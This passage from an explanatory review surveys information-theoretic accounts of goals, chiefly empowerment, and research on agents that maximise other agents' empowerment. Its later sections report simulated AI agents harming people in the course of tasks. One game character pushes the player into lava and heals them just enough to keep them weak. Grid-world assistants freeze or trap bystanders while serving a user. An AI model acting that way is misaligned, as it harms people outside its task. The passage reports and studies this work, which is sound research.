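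Delay can also be harmful, and van Dijk and colleagues mention a driver who turns into a corner at the last moment at high speed. They assume that the reward function already includes such risks, so the agent would reject the late turn as a bad policy. Whether least commitment is sensible therefore depends on how well the rewards describe the dangers.

The other interpretation is that the agent is concealing its goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(G;A|S) also measures how much an observer who knows the state learns about the goal from seeing the action. An agent that minimises it reveals as little as possible at each step. At a crossing point between two rooms, the observer doesn't know which room the agent is heading for, but the agent's next move rules out every cell in the room it turns away from. Goal-relevant information therefore peaks where the agent reveals the most about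 its goal.

This policy delays revealing the destination without reducing the total information disclosed. Someone following the car from Barcelona learns nothing about the choice between Lisbon and Granada before Madrid, but knows the destination by the end of the journey, just as they would if the driver had taken the coast road. The agent is not trying to mislead anyone, since the formula contains no observer with beliefs to manipulate. If the sign of the penalty were reversed, the driver would gain from revealing the destination and would take the coast road to Granada, so the follower would know the destination in every case as soon as the car left Barcelona.

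### Grouping goals by what they require

An agent with a small memory could also save capacity by sorting its goals into groups and remembering only the current goal's group. Van Dijk used the information bottleneck to find such groups. He fixed the number of groups and looked for the grouping that preserved the most information about the goal that is relevant to choosing an action.

In the grids, the groups consisted of neighbouring cells and tended to follow the walls. With six groups in a six-room world, they matched the rooms especially well. To find the best number of groups, van Dijk divided the goal information a grouping contained by the maximum possible for that number of groups. In worlds of four, six and nine rooms, this measure of efficiency was highest when the number of groups equalled the number of rooms. He calls the resulting groups natural abstractions of the environment.

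The efficiency measure may account for part of this agreement. When each goal belongs to exactly one group, as it did here, efficiency is highest when the groups are the same size. Rooms of similar size will therefore score well as groups, whatever their role in the agent's decisions. In a six-room world with one large room, seven groups scored best, because splitting the large room made the sizes more even. The differences were also small, and all the plotted values were between 0.97 and 1. The boundaries between groups fell at the walls and doorways, which is stronger evidence because the measure doesn't require it.

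Van Dijk found a different division when he looked for groups of goals that would make information about the agent's own position as useful as possible. Someone on a staircase, for example, can use knowledge of the current floor only by relating it to the floor they want. In a nine-room world, these groups extended across the walls and were arranged around the centre like points of a compass. He points out that this depends on the agent's actions, since knowing that a goal is in the north-east helps only if "north" and "east" move the agent in consistent directions. In a twisted world, where the same command has different effects in different cells, a useful division of this kind would probably be hard to find.

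### What the subgoals depend on

Van Dijk and colleagues claim that the information parsimony hypothesis is enough to explain how subgoals emerge, without engineers' assumptions about what a subgoal is. But the subgoals depend on which goals an agent can have and how often it has each of them, as well as on the layout of the world. In the road example, a driver who never goes to Granada always continues from Madrid to Lisbon. The driver then needs no new information in Madrid, so Madrid stops being a subgoal, although the roads haven't changed. If the driver goes to Lisbon nine times as often as to Granada, the choice in Madrid takes 0.47 bits instead of 1.

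This is arguably an advantage over methods that use only the map, because a junction matters to an agent only if it sometimes wants to go each way. But it requires someone to specify the set of goals and their probabilities. In the experiments, every free cell was an equally likely goal, which is a neutral choice for a grid but not a realistic one for an animal. The definition also requires a "significant" change, but the calculation assigns a number to every state without setting a threshold for how large a transition must be to count.

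Polani told the Convergent Science Network that the work on goal-relevant information also assumes a separation between the agent's moment-to-moment decisions and a long-term memory that stores its ultimate goal. He recalled that van Dijk called this "embrainment", by analogy with embodiment, because it fixes something about the brain instead of the body. Once the agent has a store for slowly changing goals, subgoals emerge from its interaction with its world. Polani would like to make as few such assumptions as possible, and conceded that at this stage they were "not really well founded". When the interviewer suggested that "enmindment" might be a better word, Polani agreed that he was describing a possible organisation of information processing, not the anatomy of a brain.

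Van Dijk offers some support for the assumption. He argues that any organism that can switch between coherent patterns of behaviour, beyond reacting to stimuli, must have some internal state that corresponds to a goal, and he thinks this applies even to the nematode worm *C. elegans*. He also cites studies of goal-related brain activity in humans and monkeys. These make it plausible that animals represent goals, but not that they divide the representation into a large, slow store and a small working memory. In the model, only the use of goal information adds to the quantity the agent minimises. The agent can therefore hold all 9.4 bits in the store indefinitely, so parsimony does not explain why the store exists.

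The final goal also comes from outside the model, since van Dijk and colleagues "do not discern how the current goal of an agent is selected". In his thesis, van Dijk describes a goal as an index that picks out one reward function from a set. The method can derive Madrid from Lisbon and Granada, but it cannot derive Lisbon or Granada. Without utility, parsimony again leads to zero bits, and no place on the agent's route is a subgoal.

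### States that depend on goals

Van Dijk's agents have different goals but always divide the world into the same cells. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) considers whether the states themselves should depend on the goal, using the example of a person beside a busy road. To cross, the person needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while to get a taxi they need to know which approaching cars are available taxis. The paper connects this idea with the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued in about the seventh century that people group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. People call different objects cups, for instance, because they can drink from them.

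*States as goal-directed concepts*, an earlier workshop paper (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023), presented the idea formally. An experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy makes some experiences more likely than others. Following Bowling and colleagues, the paper defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, though such a ranking is strictly a preference. All the distributions the agent ranks equally form one "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. If someone cares only about getting to the park, every route that leads there belongs to the same telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, routes that pass a café belong to a different telic state from routes that don't.

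Sanov's theorem, a result from probability theory, describes how unlikely it is that a long run of experiences will have different statistics from those the agent's policy normally produces. For N experiences, the probability shrinks roughly as 2^(−N·D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the policy's own distribution to the nearest one in the desired telic state. This divergence is an information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If an agent presses two levers at random but wants to press the left one nine times in ten, D is 0.53 bits per press. The agent learns to get closer to its goal by changing its policy to reduce D, and it doesn't need a separate reward for each press.

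Amir, Niv and Langdon applied the framework to rats that had learned to sniff an odour and then poke their noses into one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant the liquid would be in the left well, another meant the right well, and a third meant the rat could choose either. Within each block of trials, one well delivered its liquid sooner or in a larger amount. The researchers assumed that a rat's goal was a weighted sum of preferences for large rewards over small ones, short delays over long ones, and right pokes over left ones. They found the weights that best fitted each animal's behaviour. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger for the real rats than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not.

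So the rats preferred more sugar water and wanted it sooner, which an ordinary reward-based model would also predict. The experiment illustrates how one can infer a preference from behaviour, but the researchers chose the three candidate ingredients beforehand, and the method doesn't explain why a rat wants sugar water. The theory isn't meant to explain that either. It starts with the goal and derives the states, which is the reverse of trying to derive goals from the perception-action loop.

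Amir and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that their approach "shifts the burden" of explanation, since it takes the agent's possible observations and actions as given. They suggest that goals might explain these too, and cite studies of "motivated perception", in which people's desires affect what they perceive. If that is right, it is difficult to derive goals from an agent's sensors and actions, because a description of them would already reflect the agent's goals.

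## Empowerment, or the preference for states that offer control

Unlike relevant information and goal-relevant information, empowerment doesn't need a utility. Calculating it for every state requires only knowing how an agent's actions affect its later sensor readings. An agent that prefers states with higher empowerment therefore has preferences that nobody gave it.

Klyubin and colleagues developed the idea from mobility, the number of moves open to a player, which is a good indicator of a strong position in games such as Othello. They argue that organisms value many things because those things give them more options. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere promising, higher status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities.

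### The definition

Counting moves isn't enough, because two moves can have the same effect and one move can have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions into it and receives a sensor reading after the last one. The n-step empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel:

E_n(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_n; S′ | s), taken over all p(a₁, …, a_n)

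Here A₁ to A_n are the actions, S′ is the sensor reading that follows them, and n is the horizon. The agent picks the whole sequence in advance, without checking its sensors between actions.

Since a capacity does not depend on the agent's actual policy, Klyubin and colleagues compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of states an agent can bring about. It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, and highest if every action sequence has its own outcome.

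The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts with equal probabilities for all sequences and shifts probability towards those with distinctive outcomes. Each round multiplies the probability of each sequence a by 2^D(a), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. D(a) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the outcome distribution of a from the average outcome distribution of all the sequences.

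In a single step from cell 1 of the corridor, "left" and "stay" both leave the agent in cell 1, and "right" takes it to cell 2. If all three actions have a probability of 1/3, the mutual information between the action and the next position is 0.92 bits. The result of "right" is rarer, so the algorithm multiplies its probability by 3 and the other two by 1.5. After rescaling, "right" has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The two outcomes are now equally likely, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

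In a deterministic world, one round always makes the distinguishable outcomes equally likely. Empowerment is then simply the logarithm of their number. In the corridor, this gives the following values in bits:

| Horizon | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 1.585 | 2 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.585 |
| 3 steps | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2 |
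| 4 steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

With a horizon of two steps, the agent can reach all five cells from the centre but only three from either end, so it prefers the centre even without a reward. With four steps it can reach every cell from anywhere, so the preference disappears.

Noise reduces empowerment. An agent in cell 3 that can only go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment over one step. If each command sends it the wrong way a tenth of the time, it has 0.53 bits, the same as the faulty telegraph. An agent that moves at random regardless of its commands has no empowerment, however many states it passes through. For example, if every command takes it to cell 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, its next position has an entropy of 1.585 bits, but its empowerment is 0 because knowing the command doesn't help to predict the position.

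This partly answers the worry that an information measure cannot distinguish food from a trap. If cell 1 contains a trap that holds the agent permanently, the agent's actions there have no effect and its empowerment falls to 0. The agent now has a reason to treat the two ends of the corridor differently, and that reason comes from the loss of movement, not from the label "trap". Similarly, food affects empowerment only if the description of the world includes how hunger affects the agent's later actions. Salge and colleagues regard zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment is averse to dying without needing a separate drive to survive.

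### Balancing a pole

Klyubin and colleagues tried the idea on a standard problem from control theory. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and a controller has to keep it from falling by pushing the cart back and forth. The designer normally rewards the controller for keeping the pole upright. In their simulation, the agent had no reward and could only push with a force of 10 newtons in either direction. They calculated the capacity of the channel from a sequence of ten pushes, lasting 0.6 seconds, to the pole's final angle, which they sorted into 101 bins.

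Among poles that start at rest, a vertical one has the highest empowerment. Empowerment drops to zero beyond a critical angle, because the pole will fall whatever the agent does. Klyubin and colleagues then had the agent choose the push that led to the state with higher empowerment at every step. The agent balanced the pole, although it looked only eleven pushes ahead and nothing in the program specified balancing as a task.

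That agent had a complete model of its world. Jung and colleagues extended the method to agents that start without one and learn the effects of their actions as they go. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical technique that predicts the result of an untried action and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They report that an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment will balance a pole from a wide range of starting conditions. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani mention a bicycle and a marine vehicle as further cases in which maximising empowerment alone amounts to keeping something upright.

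Jung and colleagues limit the claim to problems in which the aim is to keep a system going and a wrong action ends it. Klyubin and colleagues concede that other aims are easy to think of, such as making the pole fall to the right. But an agent can easily drop an upright pole to the right, while it cannot raise one that has already fallen. They conclude that a state with high empowerment is a good one to be in when a new goal might come up at any time.

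### Evolving a sensor and noticing a book

Two other experiments in the 2008 paper used empowerment to shape an agent's sensors and its internal states. In the first, an agent on an unbounded grid could detect a signal that weakened with distance from its source. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around the agent and reported which one received the strongest signal. A program varied the positions at random and kept the layouts with the highest four-step empowerment after subtracting a small penalty for each detector.

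Within 11 cells of the source, the best sensor layouts were compact clusters, with which the agent could detect roughly where it was relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, the best layouts were arcs, with which it could detect only the source's direction. Nobody had programmed this switch. When the researchers kept the sensor fixed and evolved the agent's actions, many different designs did equally well.

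These results show what selection for empowerment would produce, but natural selection may not favour empowerment. As a better test of whether it does, Salge and colleagues propose evolving simulated agents for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises anyway.

The remaining experiment used a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog. It lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while an infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. From time to time, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 movements. The book changed how a tilt affected the sensor, so knowing whether the book was there increased the robot's empowerment. The researchers ran an evolutionary search for the two-state memory that raised empowerment the most, using only the robot's own actions and readings. Where the book made a significant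 difference to empowerment, the search tended to find memories that raised it nearly as much as direct knowledge of the book would have.

The robot came to distinguish two situations, which an agent must be able to do before it can prefer one of them, but it did not acquire a goal concerning the book.

### Why unstable states score highly

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, explain why empowerment picks out the upright pole. They consider agents too weak to force a system into any state they like. The effect of a small action is then nearly proportional to its size, and a table of sensitivities, one for each pair of action and later state, describes how the system responds. Empowerment becomes

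E = max ½ · Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢ · σᵢ), with Σσᵢ = P

The index i runs over the independent directions in which the agent can push the system. ρᵢ measures how strongly the system amplifies a push in direction i, P is the total power the agent can use, and σᵢ is the power it puts into direction i. A standard procedure called water-filling finds the best division of power, giving more to directions with more amplification. With a single direction, empowerment is 1 bit when ρ·P is 3 and 2 bits when it is 15.

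After a small knock, a hanging pendulum swings back towards where it was, while one balanced upright moves further away. If the pendulum is a metre long, the same small knock changes its angle about 2.3 times as much at the top as at the bottom after half a second. A weak agent can therefore choose between more outcomes that it can tell apart when the pendulum is at the top.

In a simulation, Tiomkin and colleagues started a pendulum at the bottom and limited the agent to a torque of 1 newton metre, so that it had to build up energy by swinging. The agent looked half a second ahead and always moved towards higher empowerment. It reached the top after about 13 seconds and then needed only tiny corrections. The method also raised and balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its two links. This is much harder because the agent cannot push the system in every direction.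 In both cases, the agent knew the equations of motion.

The analysis connects empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly nearby trajectories of a system move apart. Empowerment includes only the divergence that the agent can cause, whereas causal entropic forcing, a rule that selects actions to maximise the entropy of a system's future trajectories, also counts variety produced by chance. Tiomkin and colleagues tried a version of that rule that counts only the effects of the agent's next action, and it brought the pendulum up in about 10 seconds.

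The explanation makes the balancing experiments weaker evidence about goals in general. Engineers use upright poles as a benchmark because they are unstable, and empowerment favours unstable states that the agent can control. Success with a pole is therefore weak evidence that empowerment would lead an animal to a safe place to sleep.

### Landmarks on the map

Short-horizon empowerment depends only on an agent's immediate surroundings, yet it can reveal something about the agent's place in the wider world. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) first compared it with centrality, a measure from network theory that requires the whole map. One version of centrality ranks a place by its average distance from all the others. The paper found that global structure, in the words of its title, "is reflected in local structure". Anthony (2017) also makes the comparison in *Self-Motivated Composition of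 Strategic Action Policies*.

The corridor fits this well. The average distance to the other cells is 2.5 steps from either end, 1.75 from cells 2 and 4, and 1.5 from the centre. Two-step empowerment ranks the cells in the same order, from lowest at the ends to highest at the centre.

Empowerment can also disagree with average closeness to the rest of the map. Suppose two rooms of five by five cells share a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle, and the agent can move in four directions or stay. The doorway has the shortest average distance to the other cells. But in two steps the agent can reach only 9 cells from the doorway, compared with 13 from the centre of a room. In seven steps it can reach all 51 cells from the doorway but only 40 from the room's centre. Van Dijk's agents needed new goal information at doorways, which made doorways subgoals, so goal information and empowerment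 can identify different landmarks in the same building.

Jung and colleagues give a case in which empowerment and a task's goals coincide. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid with some internal walls, and must take a passenger from one of four marked locations to another. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up or drop off, and a fifth of its moves go in a random direction. Three-step empowerment is generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rises within two steps of the passenger, because from there the "pick up" action can change something. Once the passenger is in the car, empowerment rises around the destination instead.

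These are the subgoals of someone who wants to deliver the passenger, and Jung and colleagues found them without specifying any reward. However, they had to give the taxi the two special actions and rules about where each one works. The rise is also artificially larger at the destination than at the pick-up point, because a successful delivery resets the simulation and puts the taxi back in the middle of the grid.

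### From a ranking to a goal

Polani has described empowerment both as a source of goals and as a way of finding landmarks. The second description is closer to what the formula does. Klyubin and colleagues write that empowerment identifies only the importance of states and does not prescribe how to reach them.

The usual rule for turning the ranking into a goal is greedy. At each step the agent takes the action whose expected result has the highest empowerment. With a horizon of two steps, an agent that starts in cell 1 of the corridor moves to cell 2, then to cell 3, and stays there, so the centre has become its goal. With a horizon of one step, the same agent stops in cell 2, since cells 3 and 4 are no better.

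A greedy agent can also get stuck at a local maximum, a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. An agent that adds up the empowerment of all the states it will pass through may accept a temporary loss. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator chasing prey. The chase uses time and energy, which reduces the predator's options for a while, but a meal extends its life and so increases them later.

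In the cart and pole example, the outcome depends on the rule the agent uses to pursue empowerment. When Klyubin and colleagues included poles that were already moving, the upright pole at rest no longer had the highest empowerment. Some leaning poles that were swinging quickly back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits more. An experimenter can start the system in one of these states, but the agent cannot reach them or stay in them by its own pushes. If the agent aimed for the state with the most empowerment overall, it would therefore never reach its target. It balances the pole because it follows the ranking greedily among the states it can reach and maintain.

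Even where the ranking yields a goal, it is an odd goal to have for its own sake. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared, and preparedness as a stand-in for an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. Jung and colleagues compare an empowered agent to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle before a penalty kick. The goalkeeper stands there to dive when the ball comes. An agent in the corridor that cared only about two-step empowerment would stay in the centre forever and never use the options it had kept open.

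### Combining empowerment with a task

Goal-directed empowerment gives such an agent something to do. Catenacci Volpi and Polani define it as the capacity of the channel from action sequences to later states, restricted to choices that achieve a required level of expected utility:

max I(A₁, …, A_h; S′ | s), subject to E[Q(s, A₁, …, A_h)] ≥ Q_min

Q is the expected return from carrying out the sequence and acting optimally afterwards, h is the horizon, and Q_min is the lowest average return the agent will accept in that state. Goal-directed empowerment is the most influence the agent can keep at a given utility, whereas relevant information is a minimum at that utility.

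Suppose the agent is in cell 3, wants to reach cell 5, and loses 1 for every step. Its total return is −2 if it goes right first, −3 if it stays first, and −4 if it goes left first. With no required return, the agent has its full one-step empowerment of 1.585 bits, which it reaches by choosing the three actions with equal probability, for an average return of −3. If the average return must be at least −2, the agent has to go right and its goal-directed empowerment is 0. If the average must be at least −2.5, which allows an average delay of half a step, the agent keeps 1.30 bits by going right 62% of the time, staying 27% and going left 12%.

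A modified Blahut-Arimoto algorithm performs the calculation, adding a utility term whose weight controls how strongly the agent is committed to its task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that giving up some reward makes sense when an agent's goals change often and without warning, because the influence it retains may help with later goals. The designer still has to supply the present goal, and empowerment determines how the agent uses the freedom that goal leaves.

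Another way to combine the two is to use them in sequence. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, first trained agents in a grid world with empowerment as the only reward, then trained them to reach particular cells. If empowerment prepares an agent for goals it doesn't yet have, these agents should learn faster than agents without pre-training.

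Schneider and colleagues trained agents separately for every possible goal cell, in 835 runs per algorithm. Pre-trained agents clearly learned faster with REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when a high total reward follows them. They also learned faster when some of their moves did not go as intended. The benefit was smaller with more sophisticated algorithms, and there was no clear benefit with proximal policy optimisation, which is widely used. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes learning less erratic, which the more sophisticated algorithms already do by other means.

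Intermediate horizons also helped more than very short or very long ones. At 32 steps, nearly every cell had the same value, as in the last row of the table for the corridor. To avoid picking one horizon, Schneider and colleagues added up the empowerment for many horizons, giving each further step 0.95 times the weight of the one before. This worked best, and the exact weight made little difference.

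The experiment supports the claim that empowerment is useful preparation, at least for an agent whose goal could be anywhere on a grid. It compared agents pre-trained with empowerment to agents with no pre-training, so it doesn't show that empowerment prepares an agent better than other intrinsic motivations would.

### Whether people and animals seek empowerment

None of this shows that living things care about empowerment. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising it. They don't defend the stronger claim that organisms actually compute empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues consider unlikely.

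In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle and colleagues looked for such a preference in people. They analysed the choices of 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players looked for combinations that would work, but they also favoured making objects that they could use to make still more. This preference disappeared in a version of the game whose objects had no recognisable meanings, which suggests that players used what they knew about the real world to judge which objects would lead to others.

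Brändle and colleagues interpret the preference as an intrinsic motivation. But the goal of the game is to discover objects, so players who wanted only a long list of discoveries would also favour fruitful ingredients. The study shows that people consider how many possibilities an object opens up, though it is less clear that they value those possibilities for their own sake.

The same ambiguity is at the centre of a dispute between Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would work like the brain, and Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who writes about neuroscience and AI. Cannell believes that the brain starts with only a few simple drives, chiefly curiosity and a preference for keeping options open, and that learning turns these into most of what people want. On his view, babies gain control of their limbs because they try to control whatever matters in their surroundings.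 They then discover that their parents' opinions matter a lot, and develop a desire for status in the same way.

Byrnes agrees that people do many things that increase their empowerment, but he objects that this doesn't show they have a drive for it, because such behaviour has at least three other explanations. Evolution may have built in a more specific drive because that drive tended to have good results, people may have learned from experience that the behaviour is useful, or they may have worked this out or picked it up from others. For example, people who are quick to take revenge may benefit because others learn not to provoke them, even if they never thought of this benefit.

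Byrnes relies on cases where the benefit is too distant for an animal to have learned about it. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight. Newborn bats flap their wings before they can fly, but newborn humans don't flap their arms, even though flapping is useless to both at that age. He also doubts that an animal could calculate what will empower it, since this depends on where it will be later. A set of lock picks is useful to someone locked out in a city, but it is extra weight on a remote mountain and looks suspicious to a police officer.

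Cannell replies that an animal needs only an estimate based on what it knows at the time. A general preference for options would produce flapping in a body built like a bat's and flailing in one built like a baby's, and programs with such a preference have learned to walk. He describes a young cat and dog in his home that invented a chasing game. The cat runs because being pinned down leaves it almost no options, and he thinks this explanation is simpler than a separate drive for each kind of disadvantage. Byrnes answers that this explains why the cat runs once the game has started, but not why two animals with nothing to compete for start playing.

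The two agree on more than this suggests. Cannell accepts that the sex drive has nothing to do with empowerment, and Byrnes accepts that a general learning process explains much of what people can do. Byrnes's objection is strongest against inferences from behaviour alone. A fear of heights protects both a person's future options and their chances of having children, so watching them step back from a cliff doesn't show which of these, if either, their brain represents.

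One reader of the exchange proposed a thought experiment that distinguishes the hypotheses more clearly. A button would give the person who presses it a hundred new ways to be tortured, each available at will. Pressing it would increase the number of outcomes they could bring about, and so their empowerment, but hardly anyone would want to. One of the problems Anthony lists with empowerment is that it counts all states equally. The button would be just as unattractive if the pain did no lasting damage, so a defender of empowerment couldn't explain the aversion just by saying that injury reduces later options. People seem to want control over outcomes they already care about, and a count of distinguishable outcomes doesn't include how much they care.

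## Taking another agent's empowerment as a goal

An agent that maximises its own empowerment ends up well prepared but has no specific task. Keeping another agent's empowerment high could give it one. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggest this as a general guideline for robots that work with people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, so a robot that followed them would have to understand what "harm" means. Salge and Polani use empowerment to address similar concerns, namely the robot's self-preservation, the protection of its human partner and its response to what the human does. The robot does not need an explicit understanding of human language or conventions.

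Suppose a person stands in cell 3 of the corridor and a box blocks cell 4. In two steps the person can reach three cells, so their empowerment is 1.585 bits. If a robot removes the box, they can reach all five cells and their empowerment rises to 2.32 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore remove the box, even without information about whether the person wants to go right. It still needs information about what the person can do and perceive. This goal also discourages the robot from locking people in to protect them, because a locked room may be safe but removes most of their options.

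### A companion's three channels

Video games offer a simple place to try this. Designers usually script a game's non-player characters by hand, and the scripts fail when players or levels do something unexpected. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically motivated general companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, instead gave a companion a general drive to support the player. At each turn, coupled empowerment maximisation picks the action with the highest expected value of

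α_C · E_companion + α_P · E_player + α_T · E_transfer

E_companion and E_player are each character's own empowerment, and E_transfer is the capacity from the companion's actions to the player's later sensor readings. The designer chooses the weights, the α's. A companion at the far end of a level can't affect the player's empowerment for now, so the first two terms may give it no reason to come closer. The transfer term keeps it where it can change something the player perceives.

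An injured character can often do everything a healthy one can, at least for the next few moves. The researchers therefore made a character's actions fail more often as its health fell, so an injury to the player immediately affects the companion's goal. In the centre of the corridor, a healthy character has a one-step empowerment of 1.585 bits. At half health, when every second move fails and leaves it where it was, it has 0.585 bits.

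Polani described the result to the Convergent Science Network. The companion shot enemies that endangered the player and tried not to die itself. It also stayed out of the player's line of fire, because its calculation included every action open to the player, even shooting the companion. By default, it therefore allowed for the possibility that the player was "a psycho". When the programmers switched on a "trust flag", the companion would step into the line of fire. Polani regarded this as a first glimpse of empathy in a machine, because the companion acts on a model of what someone else could do. The model is crude, though, if programmers have to set a flag before the companion treats the player as unlikely to shoot it.

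Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, made the weight on the player's empowerment negative. The initial weights were 0.5 for the character's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer. The character looked three moves ahead, assuming that all the player's moves were equally likely. On a platform surrounded by lava, the character pushed the player off and blocked the way back. When it could also heal, it still pushed the player into the lava, then healed them just enough to survive, leaving them too weak to return. Keeping the player alive kept the character's own empowerment up, because it could continue to affect them. When the researchers reduced the weight on the character's own empowerment, it let the player die.

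So the sign of one weight determines whether a character is a companion or an adversary, and the way the two characters are coupled to the game doesn't determine that sign. The evidence for either behaviour is also informal. The QMUL Game AI Research Group (2020) describes the companion and adversary studies as qualitative and observational, and in the adversary study Guckelsberger and colleagues concentrated on the set-ups that changed behaviour the most. The scenarios show what behaviour the formula can produce, but not how reliably a companion would help.

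### Pendulums and flocks

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) calculates empowerment for agents whose actions interfere with one another. It treats an agent's actions as a signal to its own later state and everyone else's actions as noise on that channel, so each agent's best use of its channel depends on what the others are doing. The program computes this best use for each agent in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no agent could gain by changing, which is a Nash equilibrium. An egoistic agent then acts to raise its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent acts to raise that of a chosen partner.

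In the smaller experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge. Each agent sensed only its own pendulum's angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, while the tendon restrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could get both pendulums upright, although each then generally had less empowerment than an agent that dominated a weak partner. Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic. The left pendulum reached the top over a much wider range of motor strengths, including some at which the left agent could not raise it when both agents were egoistic. As with the single pendulum, nobody had specified upright as the goal.

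The larger experiment used a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. Each tended to line up with its neighbours, as in a standard physics model of flocking, but could also steer. Shah and colleagues treated each heading as an arrow of length 1 and measured the flock's order as the length of the average arrow. The order is 1 if all the agents head the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. Without steering, the order rose towards 1 and average empowerment fell steadily, because an agent in an aligned flock has little control over its own heading. With egoistic steering, empowerment stayed much higher and the order stayed near 0. The order was low because the flock had split into two streams moving past each other, rather than because the headings were random. The distribution of headings had two peaks in roughly opposite directions.

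This pattern depends on what the agents sense. Shah and colleagues contrast it with a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner in which agents kept as many different future views open as possible and formed a cohesive, aligned flock. Neither result establishes how real birds behave, and Shah and colleagues leave fitting their model to real flocks for later work.

In another simulation, all but one of the agents in a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader moved against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with each other and so gave up their own freedom of direction.

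### What bystanders lose

The leader's followers gave up their freedom because their own rule required it, but someone outside the arrangement can lose freedom too. For example, if a person is in cell 2 of the corridor, a bystander is in cell 5 and a box is in cell 3, the person and the bystander can each reach two cells over two steps, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. If a robot that serves the person then moves the box to cell 4, the person can reach three cells and has 1.585 bits, while the bystander can no longer move and has 0 bits.

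In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this happens. They generated random five-by-five grids containing walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal cell and received a new one on reaching it. One assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. Empowerment was measured over three steps as the mutual information between an agent's actions and the later state, given how everyone actually behaved, so it reflects the influence an agent had rather than the most it could have had. An assistant disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of grids in which this happened, with 100 grids per row.

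| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant differed significantly only in the last two rows. When they could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the assistant that had inferred the user's goal did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander as interference. Not knowing the user's goal made the assistant that maximised empowerment less harmful to the bystander here, because it already assumed that the bystander moved randomly when it calculated the user's options and so had less reason to freeze them.

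Maximising empowerment caused harm in other ways. One assistant that could only push boxes stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The second case counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. If the baseline were no assistant, leaving the bystander trapped would take nothing away from them. The definition also counts any loss, however small, so the percentages measure how common losses were but not how serious.

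An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the corridor, the sum is 2 bits with the box in cell 3 and 1.585 bits with the box in cell 4, so the robot leaves the box where it is. That protects the bystander but doesn't help the person if they wanted to get to cell 3. Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a preliminary test. In 106 grids where the first kind of assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, but the user collected significantly less reward. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and point out that there is no ground truth about whom to favour.

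### Having options and getting what one wants

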